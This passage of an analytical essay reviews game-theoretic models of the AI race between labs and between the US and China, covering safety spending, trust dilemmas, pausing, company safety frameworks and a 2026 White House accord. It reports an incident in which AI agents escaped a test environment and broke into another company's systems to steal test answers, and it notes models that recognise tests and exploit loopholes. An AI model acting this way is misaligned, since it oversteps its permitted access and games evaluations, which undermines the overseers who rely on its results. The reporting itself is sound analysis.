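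Information therefore helps in their model for a reason missing from the 2013 one. A team that chooses only once can use what it learns about a rival to decide whether to gamble, but competitors who keep adjusting can use it to hold each other to a slower pace. The United States and China seem closer to the second case, since they will watch each other for years. Secrecy might still be safer in a final sprint, when there is no time to respond.

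### Dividing an industry among more firms

In the 2013 model, each extra team brings its own capability, so adding teams also adds resources to the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead keeps total resources fixed and splits them among more firms. The firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people, and each divides its resources between speed and safety. Having more firms shifts resources towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it does.

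They also find that above a critical number of firms, everyone keeps racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it might as well try to win. This is more troubling than ordinary corner-cutting, because each firm could understand the danger perfectly and still have no reason to leave the race.

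Giving each firm more computing power always brings AGI closer. With few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they spend part of the extra resources on safety, but above the critical number of firms, it increases the risk. Restricting chips could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with only a few developers.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts illustrative numbers on the effect of competition. In this model, labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, while safety stays at 5%:

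| Labs | Computing power spent on capability | Months to AI better than top human experts | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

Time is measured from when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning. The row for three labs is an input, taken largely from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, so the differences between rows are more informative than the levels. Those differences also depend on Gan's assumption that, at any given speed, the industry's total danger is the same however many labs there are. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, labs don't necessarily race harder as more join, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which run from one lab to five.

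Gan also breaks down the pressure to hurry. Under a common rule for all three labs, another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the accumulated hazard by 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab would accept the delay only if it lowered the hazard by about 8.3 points. Of this, 0.25 comes from postponed profits, 0.5 from the lab bearing only a third of the danger it creates, and 7.5 from the business a month's lead helps it take from the others. The 7.5 is the value needed to make the labs race at the speed Gan assumes, not a measurement of real firms.

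If every lab published its research findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and Gan's labs would slow to the pace set by the common rule. This differs from the public information in the 2013 model, where teams know how strong their rivals are but can't use their discoveries. Real labs publish late and withhold some findings. Publication would also help foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out.

### More than one winner, and a regulator

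In the 2013 model, one winner takes the whole prize, and only the winner's precautions matter. Making the contest less winner-take-all weakens the incentive to race but doesn't remove it. In Gan's model, labs still race even though the losers keep a valuable business and a lab that is a year ahead of two equal rivals wins the main prize only 55% of the time.

Competitors have even less reason to spend on safety when the risk of disaster depends on the loser's precautions as well as the winner's. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider races in which both sides run dangerous tests along the way. Each side then benefits less from its own care, because the other's carelessness can still cause a disaster. If both sides' precautions matter equally and hostility is at its maximum, states that don't know their capabilities may choose only half as much safety as they would if the winner's precautions alone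 mattered.

Some firms might prefer to release an AI system after their competitors do. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that each decide whether to release a system now or test it further. The first to release gets a larger market share, which can push both into releasing too early. But if their systems are similar and private testing is unreliable, each may wait for the other to release first and reveal the dangers. Competition can then lead to too few early releases. For ordinary products, this is a useful correction to the view that competition makes firms release too early. It is less reassuring about superintelligence, because Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm.

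In Gan's model, a regulator makes the most difference. The best common limit on the three labs' research extends the 18 months to 69 and cuts the risk from 75% to 6%. If a rule instead makes every lab use 25% of its computing power for safety, without limiting speed, the labs put all the rest into research and the risk falls only to about 54%. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race.

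Choi and colleagues suggest making firms liable for more of the harm they cause, and regulating them directly where liability isn't enough. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think a cautious public project could help by encouraging private firms to be more careful. Since no one can impose such measures on the United States and China, restraint between the two has to start with an agreement or with one side slowing down alone.

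The models disagree about how much one lab can achieve by slowing down on its own. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals slow down too if one firm can convincingly commit to caution. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, and the others may even speed up. After one lab slows down slightly, the others follow only if the ratio of the prize to the business a losing lab keeps is greater than *N*(*N* − 2), where *N* is the number of labs. With five labs, the prize has to be more than fifteen times as large as that business, but with two the threshold is zero, so the other lab always slows down at least a little. That is mildly encouraging for a contest between two great powers, if governments respond to incentives roughly as Gan's profit-seeking labs do.

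## Whether fear of losing control stops a race

Racing leads competitors to spend less on safety, but fear of a disaster might keep them from racing at all. The 2013 model could not test this, because its teams are already racing and choose only how careful to be.

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose between racing to build superintelligence and holding back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 0.5, as if they had equal chances of winning safely later. If only one races, it wins with probability 0.85 and gets a payoff of 1. With probability 0.15 it loses control of its AI, and both states get −*C*. If both race, the probability of losing control is still 0.15, and they are equally likely to win. A state gets 0 if its rival wins.

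A therefore gets 0.85 − 0.15*C* if it races alone, −0.15*C* if only B races, and 0.425 − 0.15*C* if both race. The table gives A's payoffs for two values of *C*, and for a case where a second racer doubles the risk of disaster to 0.30. B's payoffs mirror A's.

| | *C* = 1 | *C* = 4 | *C* = 4, two racers double the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Only A races | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
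| Only B races | −0.15 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| Both race | 0.275 | −0.175 | −0.85 |
| A's best choice | Race | Do what B does | Hold back |

If a disaster is as bad as victory is good (*C* = 1), A does better by racing, whatever B does. It gets 0.70 instead of 0.50 if B holds back, and 0.275 instead of −0.15 if B races. B reasons the same way, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and get 0.275, although each would get 0.50 if both held back.

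If *C* is 4, A gets only 0.25 from racing while B holds back, so it would rather hold back too. But if B races, A still races, because racing then gives it −0.175 and holding back gives it −0.60. This is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and races only if it expects the other to race. Mutual restraint and a race are now both Nash equilibria.

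In the last column, A loses more by joining a race (−0.85) than by staying out (−0.60). Holding back is therefore best whatever B does, so neither state has to trust the other. This case is realistic if the loser's AI can also escape control, but less so if the first superintelligence prevents anyone from building a second.

With a fixed risk of 0.15, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma when *C* passes about 2.3. This threshold depends on how much mutual restraint is worth. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, uses a similar game in which mutual restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence and is worth 0. A 15% risk then deters a state from racing alone only if *C* is above about 5.7. States should therefore find it easier to agree to delay superintelligence than to give it up. According to the post, a 10% risk creates a trust dilemma if disaster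 is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and a 1% risk is enough if disaster is 99 times as bad.

### How much trust restraint needs

In a trust dilemma, A's choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to race. With *C* = 4, A should hold back if it puts that probability below 37%. With *C* = 10, the limit rises to 73%, because a race would be so bad that A will accept a large risk of holding back alone. Greater fear therefore makes restraint more attractive and less easily undone by distrust.

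The post says that however bad losing is, it never turns a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. This is right, because the two differ in whether A would race against a state that holds back, and A cannot lose that race. But how bad losing is greatly affects how much trust A needs. If defeat is as bad as a disaster (−4 instead of 0), A should hold back only if it thinks the chance of B racing is below about 11%. Two governments that each see defeat as ruin may therefore fail to achieve restraint even if both want it.

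Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, address governments of this kind. They start from two assumptions that supporters of an American race already make. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, which would have to be large enough to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. The other is that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with their own survival. They don't defend either assumption, but argue that anyone who accepts both should not want to race.

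If the advantage is decisive, a rival that sees it coming has a reason to attack before the project is complete. Losing control of the AI would also be ruinous for its builder, since a system that can defeat any army can defeat its builder's own army. Katzke and Futerman think loss of control is especially likely under this assumption. A decisive advantage requires AI to improve very quickly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. Methods of control are least likely to keep pace when change is that rapid. The few people in charge of a superintelligence could also overpower the rest of their government, so an American victory might end the democracy that the race was supposed to defend.

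Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma. Their argument is a good reply to someone who wants to race because the prize is so large, since much of the danger grows with the prize. It doesn't show that every such race is a trust dilemma. They write as if any non-negligible chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval would make both states prefer not to build, but at *C* = 1 even a 15% chance still leaves a prisoner's dilemma.

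One of their own examples shows how a frightened state can still go ahead. The United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it instead, which it considers just as bad, so it goes ahead. To change its mind, it would have to believe that the chance of a Chinese project was below 10%, which takes good but not perfect monitoring.

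### A leader and a laggard

The two states in these games are equally strong, but American developers are some months ahead of Chinese ones. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leader and a laggard who each either pause or race. In the model, a state that pauses can still win, slowly but with complete safety. A state that races is faster, but if it wins it causes a disaster 15% of the time, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Each state's choice depends on the size of the lead, the winner's advantage over the loser, how harmful a disaster would be and how uncertain the technology is.

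Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations. In "Safe Harmony" both states pause, because a disaster would be so bad that neither would gain from racing. In "Preemption" both race, which happens most easily when they are nearly level. "Trust" is the trust dilemma. In "Subversion" the leader pauses and the laggard races.

In a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, their formulas predict that evenly matched states will race if the harm from a disaster is less than about 1.6 times the value of victory. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the states face a trust dilemma, and above that each pauses whatever the other does. Restraint becomes easier if the winner's advantage falls by 30% or if uncertainty about the technology doubles, since either change lowers the 1.6 threshold to about 0.8.

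Subversion, in which the laggard races while the leader pauses, requires a bigger lead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice, and a disaster is twice as bad as victory is good. By racing against a paused leader, the laggard raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%, and its expected payoff from 0.12 to 0.21. The leader still does better to pause (0.51) than to race as well (0.45), because it will probably win anyway and racing would mostly add danger. The leader therefore pauses and faces a 38% chance of defeat, with a risk of disaster of about 6%.

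In this example, the laggard also pauses if a disaster would be more than about 3.6 times as bad as victory would be good. Below that ratio, the laggard doesn't pause even if the leader does. This is a problem for the hope that the United States could use its lead to slow down safely. Caution might be sensible for the United States and still leave China with a good reason to hurry, even if both governments consider a disaster equally bad.

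### Slowing down together

Each state in these models chooses once, whereas the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can change their development speed at any moment. A firm's capability is all the development it has done so far. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research and in institutions, rises at a fixed fraction of full speed. A disaster can strike only while at least one firm's capability is above the threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The yearly risk of disaster, or hazard, may grow as the more capable firm gets further above the threshold.

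Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Suppose profits grow by 6% a year when both firms race, and safety advances at half the racing speed. If both firms instead pace themselves to stay at the threshold, their profits grow by 3% a year with no risk. Racing adds three percentage points of growth a year, so joint pacing is worth more than joint racing once the effective hazard exceeds 3% a year. The effective hazard is the constant yearly risk that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the changing risk the firms face.

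Below that cutoff, only racing is an equilibrium. Above it, lasting joint pacing is also an equilibrium, and racing remains one until the hazard passes a second cutoff. The second cutoff depends on how much a firm gains from its own development, not on how much it loses from its rival's. Suppose a year of a firm's own full-speed work raises its profits by 10% and a year of its rival's lowers them by 4%. Racing is then the only equilibrium when the hazard is below 3%, both are equilibria between 3% and 5%, and pacing is the only one above 5%.

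Between the cutoffs, both firms would earn more if both paced, yet both may race because each correctly expects the other to. If its rival will race regardless, a firm that slows down gives up its lead and avoids danger only until the rival catches up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down until its rival draws level and then resumes racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced all along.

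The 3% cutoff is an illustration, not an estimate for AI. The cutoff rises in proportion to the growth that racing offers, so if joint racing raised profits by 30% a year, the cutoff would be 15%. Faster safety research lowers the cutoff. With 6% growth and safety advancing at three quarters of full speed, pacing beats racing once the hazard exceeds 1.5%. Alignment research can therefore make restraint easier to sustain as well as make AI safer. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, although the firms in their model care only about profits. They note that pacing is easier to support if the players also count the harm to society, as a government presumably would.

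The timing of restraint also matters. If AI is already far beyond what anyone can make safe, the leader may keep racing even when the hazard is high. In this model, existing systems stay dangerous during a pause until safety catches up, so a long pause means years of risk without growth. Two competitors who could have agreed early on to pace themselves might later find that doing so is no longer worthwhile.

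In the middle range, pacing also depends on how long a firm can hide new capabilities before it deploys them. If the safe pace is half of full speed, a firm that cheats in secret for a year gains a lead worth six months of full-speed work. Pacing can survive longer periods of secrecy when the danger is greater. With the growth figures above, a discount rate of 8% a year and a constant hazard of 4% a year, the limit is nearly 13 years. With a hazard of 3.2%, it is about two years. AI may move much faster than this. If growth, hazard and discounting were all ten times higher, these limits would fall to about 15 months and two and a half months.

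Above the second cutoff, pacing holds no matter how long cheating takes to detect, because cheating isn't worthwhile even if nobody notices. But Fudenberg and Koh assume that hidden systems are harmless until their makers deploy them. A superintelligence might escape from the laboratory before it is deployed, which would make secrecy more dangerous than their model implies.

An earlier model by the same economists, in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), concerns firms that stop for good. It was prompted by the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who both said at Davos in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too. In the model, being willing to stop if the other does can be enough for both firms to stop. If they see each other's decisions immediately and know that they are both rational, they stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops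 there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If the firms learn of a stop too slowly, there are also equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

In a version of the model where stopping at once would be best for both firms, disaster is still certain in every equilibrium if each firm has too little trust that the other is rational enough to stop. With somewhat more trust, the firms may either stop immediately or race until disaster strikes. Better monitoring can backfire at this level of trust, because a firm that will soon learn of its rival's decision is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

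### The argument that fear makes no difference

In the first two columns of the payoff table, when B races, A gains 0.425 by racing too, whether the loss from a disaster is 1 or 4. The possible disaster lowers A's payoff by the same amount whatever A does, so it doesn't affect whether racing is A's better choice. Tan (2026) bases a theory of the AI race on this "cancellation effect" in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (first version December 2025).

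In Tan's game, the first state to deploy AGI takes nearly the whole prize if the system is safe. If it isn't safe, both states suffer the same loss. Suppose the prize is worth 1, deploying subtracts 0.1 from a state's payoff, the system is safe 85% of the time, and each state loses 10 in a disaster. A state that deploys has an expected payoff of −0.75, but if it waits and its rival deploys, its expected payoff is −1.5. A state that expects its rival to deploy therefore does better by deploying first, and this would be true even if each state lost 100 in a disaster.

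Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which states deploy AI despite an expected loss. A worse potential disaster enlarges this region, because deployment has a negative expected value in more cases and the states still go ahead. Tan therefore doubts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, would stop a race. It would convince both sides that a disaster could be worse than they thought, but wouldn't change their choice.

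Fear can even speed up the race if each state trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Suppose a state thinks its own system has an 85% chance of being safe and its rival's only 75%. If it counts a disaster as a loss of 10, deploying first is worth an extra 1, because it believes this lowers everyone's risk of disaster by 10 percentage points. Tan calls this a "saviour premium". If both states think this way, at least one is wrong about whose system is safer, and each becomes more eager to deploy as its fear grows.

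Tan's remedies make the two outcomes differ. A state or company could post a deposit that it would forfeit if it deployed AI without a safety certificate. Alternatively, the winner could share the prize. If the loss from a disaster is 4 and the other numbers stay the same, the loser must receive about 46% of the prize before the winner will wait as long as is best for both. A state expecting to win would be reluctant to promise such a nearly equal split.

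Tan contrasts this result with that of *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). In the report's model, cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived costs of AGI exceed the advantage of being first, although both countries may still choose to speed up. According to Tan, the results differ because the countries in the RAND model choose before the race begins, while the states in the cancellation model are already racing.

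That explanation is incomplete, because the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* are also racing and can still slow down together. The models differ in whether they assume that holding back can change what the rival does. Tan's states compare deploying first with letting the rival deploy, and leave out the possibility that nobody does. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can both hold back because each sees the other slow down and responds. Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons supports this reading. There, waiting preserves the peace, and a worse war makes a first strike less attractive. If waiting could preserve the peace between states building AI, a worse disaster would deter them too.

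The cancellation also requires that a second racer add no risk. It fails in the last column of the payoff table, where A's entry makes a disaster more likely, so A can avoid some of the danger by staying out.

Each assumption about the rival fits a different stage of a race. While superintelligence is still years away, governments can see much of what their rivals are doing and have time to respond, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. In the last weeks of a project that nobody can stop, Tan's comparison is more realistic. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring could restore caution while a rival is far from deploying, but expects a sprint near the end unless the states have agreed to share the prize. Fear is therefore most useful early, when it can still lead to an arrangement that prevents that sprint.

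### What leaders believe about the risk

Nobody knows the real value of *C* or the chance of disaster, so governments will act on what they believe. With *C* = 4, a state that expects its rival to hold back will race if it thinks the risk of disaster is below 10%, and hold back if it thinks the risk is higher. Suppose the true risk is 15%. A knows this, but B thinks it is 2%. B expects 0.90 from racing alone, so it races. A then races too, despite knowing the risk, because it expects −0.175 from racing and −0.60 from holding back while B races.

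Both governments can estimate the risk correctly and still race. If A wrongly thinks that B isn't worried, A will expect B to race and do so itself. Conversely, if the true risk were only 2% but both governments believed it was 15%, and each knew that the other believed it, they could hold back. Scientific evidence about the danger can prevent a race only if it convinces both governments and each can tell that the other is convinced. Abraham and colleagues similarly expect incentives to favour acceleration until coordination rests on common knowledge of the dangers. Their model assumes that both countries see the same benefits and risks.

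Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI training, which more than 30,000 people signed, and the Bletchley Declaration of the same year, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from AI. They also cite the government safety institutes that followed. These examples are good evidence that concern has spread, but only weakly indicate what a president would do if a rival seemed close to winning. Roussel and colleagues accept that concern among researchers and the public doesn't always change policy.

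Leaders' statements are mixed evidence of whether they fear losing control of AI. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests a large prize and doesn't mention a shared disaster. According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a recent speech, and Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have each put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more. Such statements are hard to interpret because a leader might exaggerate the danger to slow a rival down, or play it down to reassure voters and investors.

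Leaders may also value the outcomes differently from the people they govern. One reader of the post observed that building superintelligence quickly could determine whether an individual decision-maker dies of old age or lives more or less forever. An ageing leader who believed that might accept a risk that most of the population would refuse.

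## What competition between AI companies has done to safety work

If the theoretical models of underinvestment are right, several years of competition to build the most capable AI should have had some visible effect on companies' safety work. There are signs of an effect, but companies publish few of the numbers needed to tell how large it is.

Gan, for example, had to assume that labs spend 5% of their computing power on safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI risks and informing the public about them, which could mean many different percentages. OpenAI gave a figure in July 2023, when it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of superintelligence. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received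 that much, and OpenAI dissolved it the same month. Competition may explain the broken promise, since products and safety research need the same chips, but disagreements among OpenAI's leaders may also explain it.

Safety staff are also hard to count. An engineer who trains a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful, and one company may count that job as safety work while another doesn't.

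The evidence on testing time is clearer. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, while one person who had tested GPT-4 recalled having six months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That could be true, and the number of days is a poor measure of how much testers learn. But Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so testers with less time would need considerably better tools to learn as much as before.

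The US government caused some of the delays in 2026. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The time between finishing a model and releasing it is therefore no longer a reliable measure of how cautious a company chose to be.

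### Promises that depend on rivals

Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. These documents set out how a company will manage risks as its models improve. Most of the commitments are voluntary, and two of the most important now refer to what competitors do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets two levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical", and requires stronger safeguards at each. It also allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI reasons that once a dangerous system is available elsewhere,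 strict safeguards on its own system prevent less harm.

This reasoning works better for misuse than for loss of control. If a criminal can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, OpenAI's refusal may change little. But if a rival's model might escape its developer's control, a second such model adds to the danger.

The conditions also limit how far standards can fall. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, OpenAI requires 8, and a rival releases a system at 4. OpenAI could then lower its requirement to just above 4 if it judged that this added little risk. Two companies that both promised to stay above the other could not keep undercutting each other. But a third company with no such promise could lead both to lower their standards, so the least careful developer would strongly influence everyone's minimum.

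Anthropic's original *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. In version 3, from February 2026, Anthropic no longer makes that promise unconditionally. The new version separates the measures Anthropic will take regardless of what others do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would be less able to do useful safety research. It also gave reasons less related to rivals, including the difficulty of telling from tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In place of the old promise, it committed to publishing safety goals and regular risk reports. TIME reported that Anthropic would still delay development if it thought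 it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

Both companies have adopted a strategy like that of a player in a trust dilemma, who holds back only if others do. In June 2026, Anthropic applied the same reasoning to a pause. In a passage quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, it wrote that a meaningful pause would require well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai called the company's reasons pragmatic, because a lab that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer.

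Gan's model supports Anthropic's view that stopping alone achieves much less than stopping together, but not the stronger view that stopping alone could make the world less safe. If one of the three racing labs almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is large, but it is only 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three labs. However, Gan assumes that all labs are equally careful, so the model leaves out the harm Anthropic fears most, which is that the most careful developer would no longer be at the frontier.

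In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought this might have crossed the "Critical" threshold, at which OpenAI has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. OpenAI had not confirmed whether the incident crossed that threshold, but it deactivated the research prototype involved. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So a company in a fierce contest can stop for a while without waiting for its rivals. But a short halt after a public embarrassment sets a company back much less than a year's delay would, and nobody outside OpenAI decided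 whether the threshold had been reached.

Customers can also use competition to weaken a company's limits on how its AI is used. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter accusing officials of trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in" (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*). The tactic works only if each company is unsure what the others will do, so the employees wrote the letter partly to let one another know where they stood.

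### Separating rivalry from other causes

A company may shorten its tests because it is racing competitors or because it has found a better way to test. Telling which requires comparing similar work done under more and less competition, and some of the best evidence of this kind comes from biology.

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied scientists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins. The scientists deposit their results in a public database, which records objective measures of each structure's quality. Whoever publishes first gets most of the credit. Hill and Stein estimated how important each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure, and found that the most promising proteins attracted more competing teams. Those teams finished sooner and produced worse structures.

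Important proteins might be harder to work on, which would also make the results worse. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at research groups whose job was to solve many structures and who had less to gain from being first. The link between a protein's promise and poor quality was much weaker among these groups, which is good evidence that the race lowered quality.

The comparison with AI is suggestive because in both fields people can work faster by taking less care, and the most valuable projects attract the most rivals. But a biologist who rushes loses little if a protein structure is slightly blurred, and another team can improve it later. An AI company can lose customers if its product fails badly in public, which gives it a reason for care that the biologists lacked. If it makes a mistake with a superintelligence, it may not be able to correct it.

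No comparable dataset exists for AI developers, so Gan instead calculates how much rivalry might matter under stated assumptions. Two things make the three labs hurry. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning the main commercial prize, and each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates. Gan removes these causes separately and together:

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Months to AI better than top human experts | Risk of catastrophe |
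|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| The best common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Making the prize independent of speed closes 91% of the gap in risk between the race and the best common rule if it is done first. If each lab first has to count all the danger from its own research, while still competing for the prize, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the competition then closes only 39% of the original gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other, since a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to every benefit of speed. Averaging the two orders, Gan attributes 65% of the gap to competition for the prize.

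The result also depends on how dangerous AI is. When Gan repeated the calculation with a risk of 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share of the gap fell to 44%, and racing added 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. If the risk is below about 12%, the labs in the model don't race at the assumed speed, however strong the contest is. In surveys Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk of catastrophe are 5 to 10%, but those estimates don't assume an all-out race, which should raise the risk.

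Gan's numbers are best read as what follows from a particular view of the danger. If the 75% estimate were right, a modest delay that added one year to an eighteen-month race would cut the risk to 47%, which is a large improvement but still a terrible risk.

### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Gan's account of the text, each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards.

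The safety accord that Trump and AI company CEOs signed has no penalties. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes it as voluntary but "morally binding", and the text leaves open whether Congress should later turn the steps into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and supports building data centres quickly.

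Audits could reduce risk by making companies spend more on safety or spend the money better. In Gan's model, competition would undo part of this benefit. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept to the same speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But safer development also makes speed less dangerous, so each lab raises its research from 50% to 61% of its computing power. The risk then falls only to 66%, and about a quarter of the gain is lost. Requiring every lab to devote 25% of its computing power to safety would leave the risk at about 54% by itself, but at 4% if a common rule also limited speed.

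Audits might do more than Gan's model accounts for, because it leaves out how well auditors detect problems, and a company that knows an outsider will find its shortcuts may take fewer of them. The regular meetings could also lead to agreements on speed. But the accord does not require companies to publish their audit results, so rivals may learn little about how careful the others are. This is a serious weakness if companies want to hold back only when others do.

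### Safety that customers will pay for

Competition can also increase spending on safety, because businesses don't want AI that gives illegal advice or insults their customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies an AI model and several competing firms that use it. In one example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies suffer the reputational damage or penalties from such accidents, and both they and the supplier can pay for extra safety training.

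Tsoy finds that competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's total profit. An example using Tsoy's formulas shows why. Suppose two firms sell similar services (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical), nobody will pay more than $1 for a unit, and each unit costs 40 cents to supply, including the cost of accidents. If one firm reduces its accidents enough to save 5 cents a unit, its profit rises by about 30% before it pays for the safety work, while the other's falls by about 11%. More than a third of the safer firm's gain comes at its rival's expense, so each firm has a stronger reason to invest in safety than it would if the two shared their profits.

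This is a good reason to doubt that competition always reduces safety, and it helps explain why companies work hard to stop their chatbots from producing abuse or nonsense. But in Tsoy's model, the firms that overspend on safety are the supplier's customers. The supplier, whose position is closer to that of Anthropic or OpenAI, may spend too little because its safety work benefits every customer and it can't collect the full value in fees. Tsoy mainly studies a single supplier, so the main result isn't about a race between suppliers.

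The model also leaves out most of the problem that the incompatibility argument is about. Tsoy covers frequent, minor errors and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. Customers can notice such errors and switch suppliers, but they can't easily tell whether an AI would behave well if it had the chance to escape control, and they can't punish a supplier after a catastrophe that destroys the market. The model also omits the safety tax, because it assumes that extra safety spending never makes the AI less useful. A legal minimum standard raises safety spending in the model, but a strict one reduces profits and might drive the supplier out of the market.

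Competition may push companies towards reliability and away from precautions whose benefits customers can't see. A company's products could behave better every year while the company does too little about loss of control. Total safety budgets would not reveal this, even if companies published them.

### Employees ask for a way to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety research and institutions can keep up. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories thought companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to control the results. They wrote that every company and country was "under intense competitive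 pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Axios reports that OpenAI helped shape its wording.

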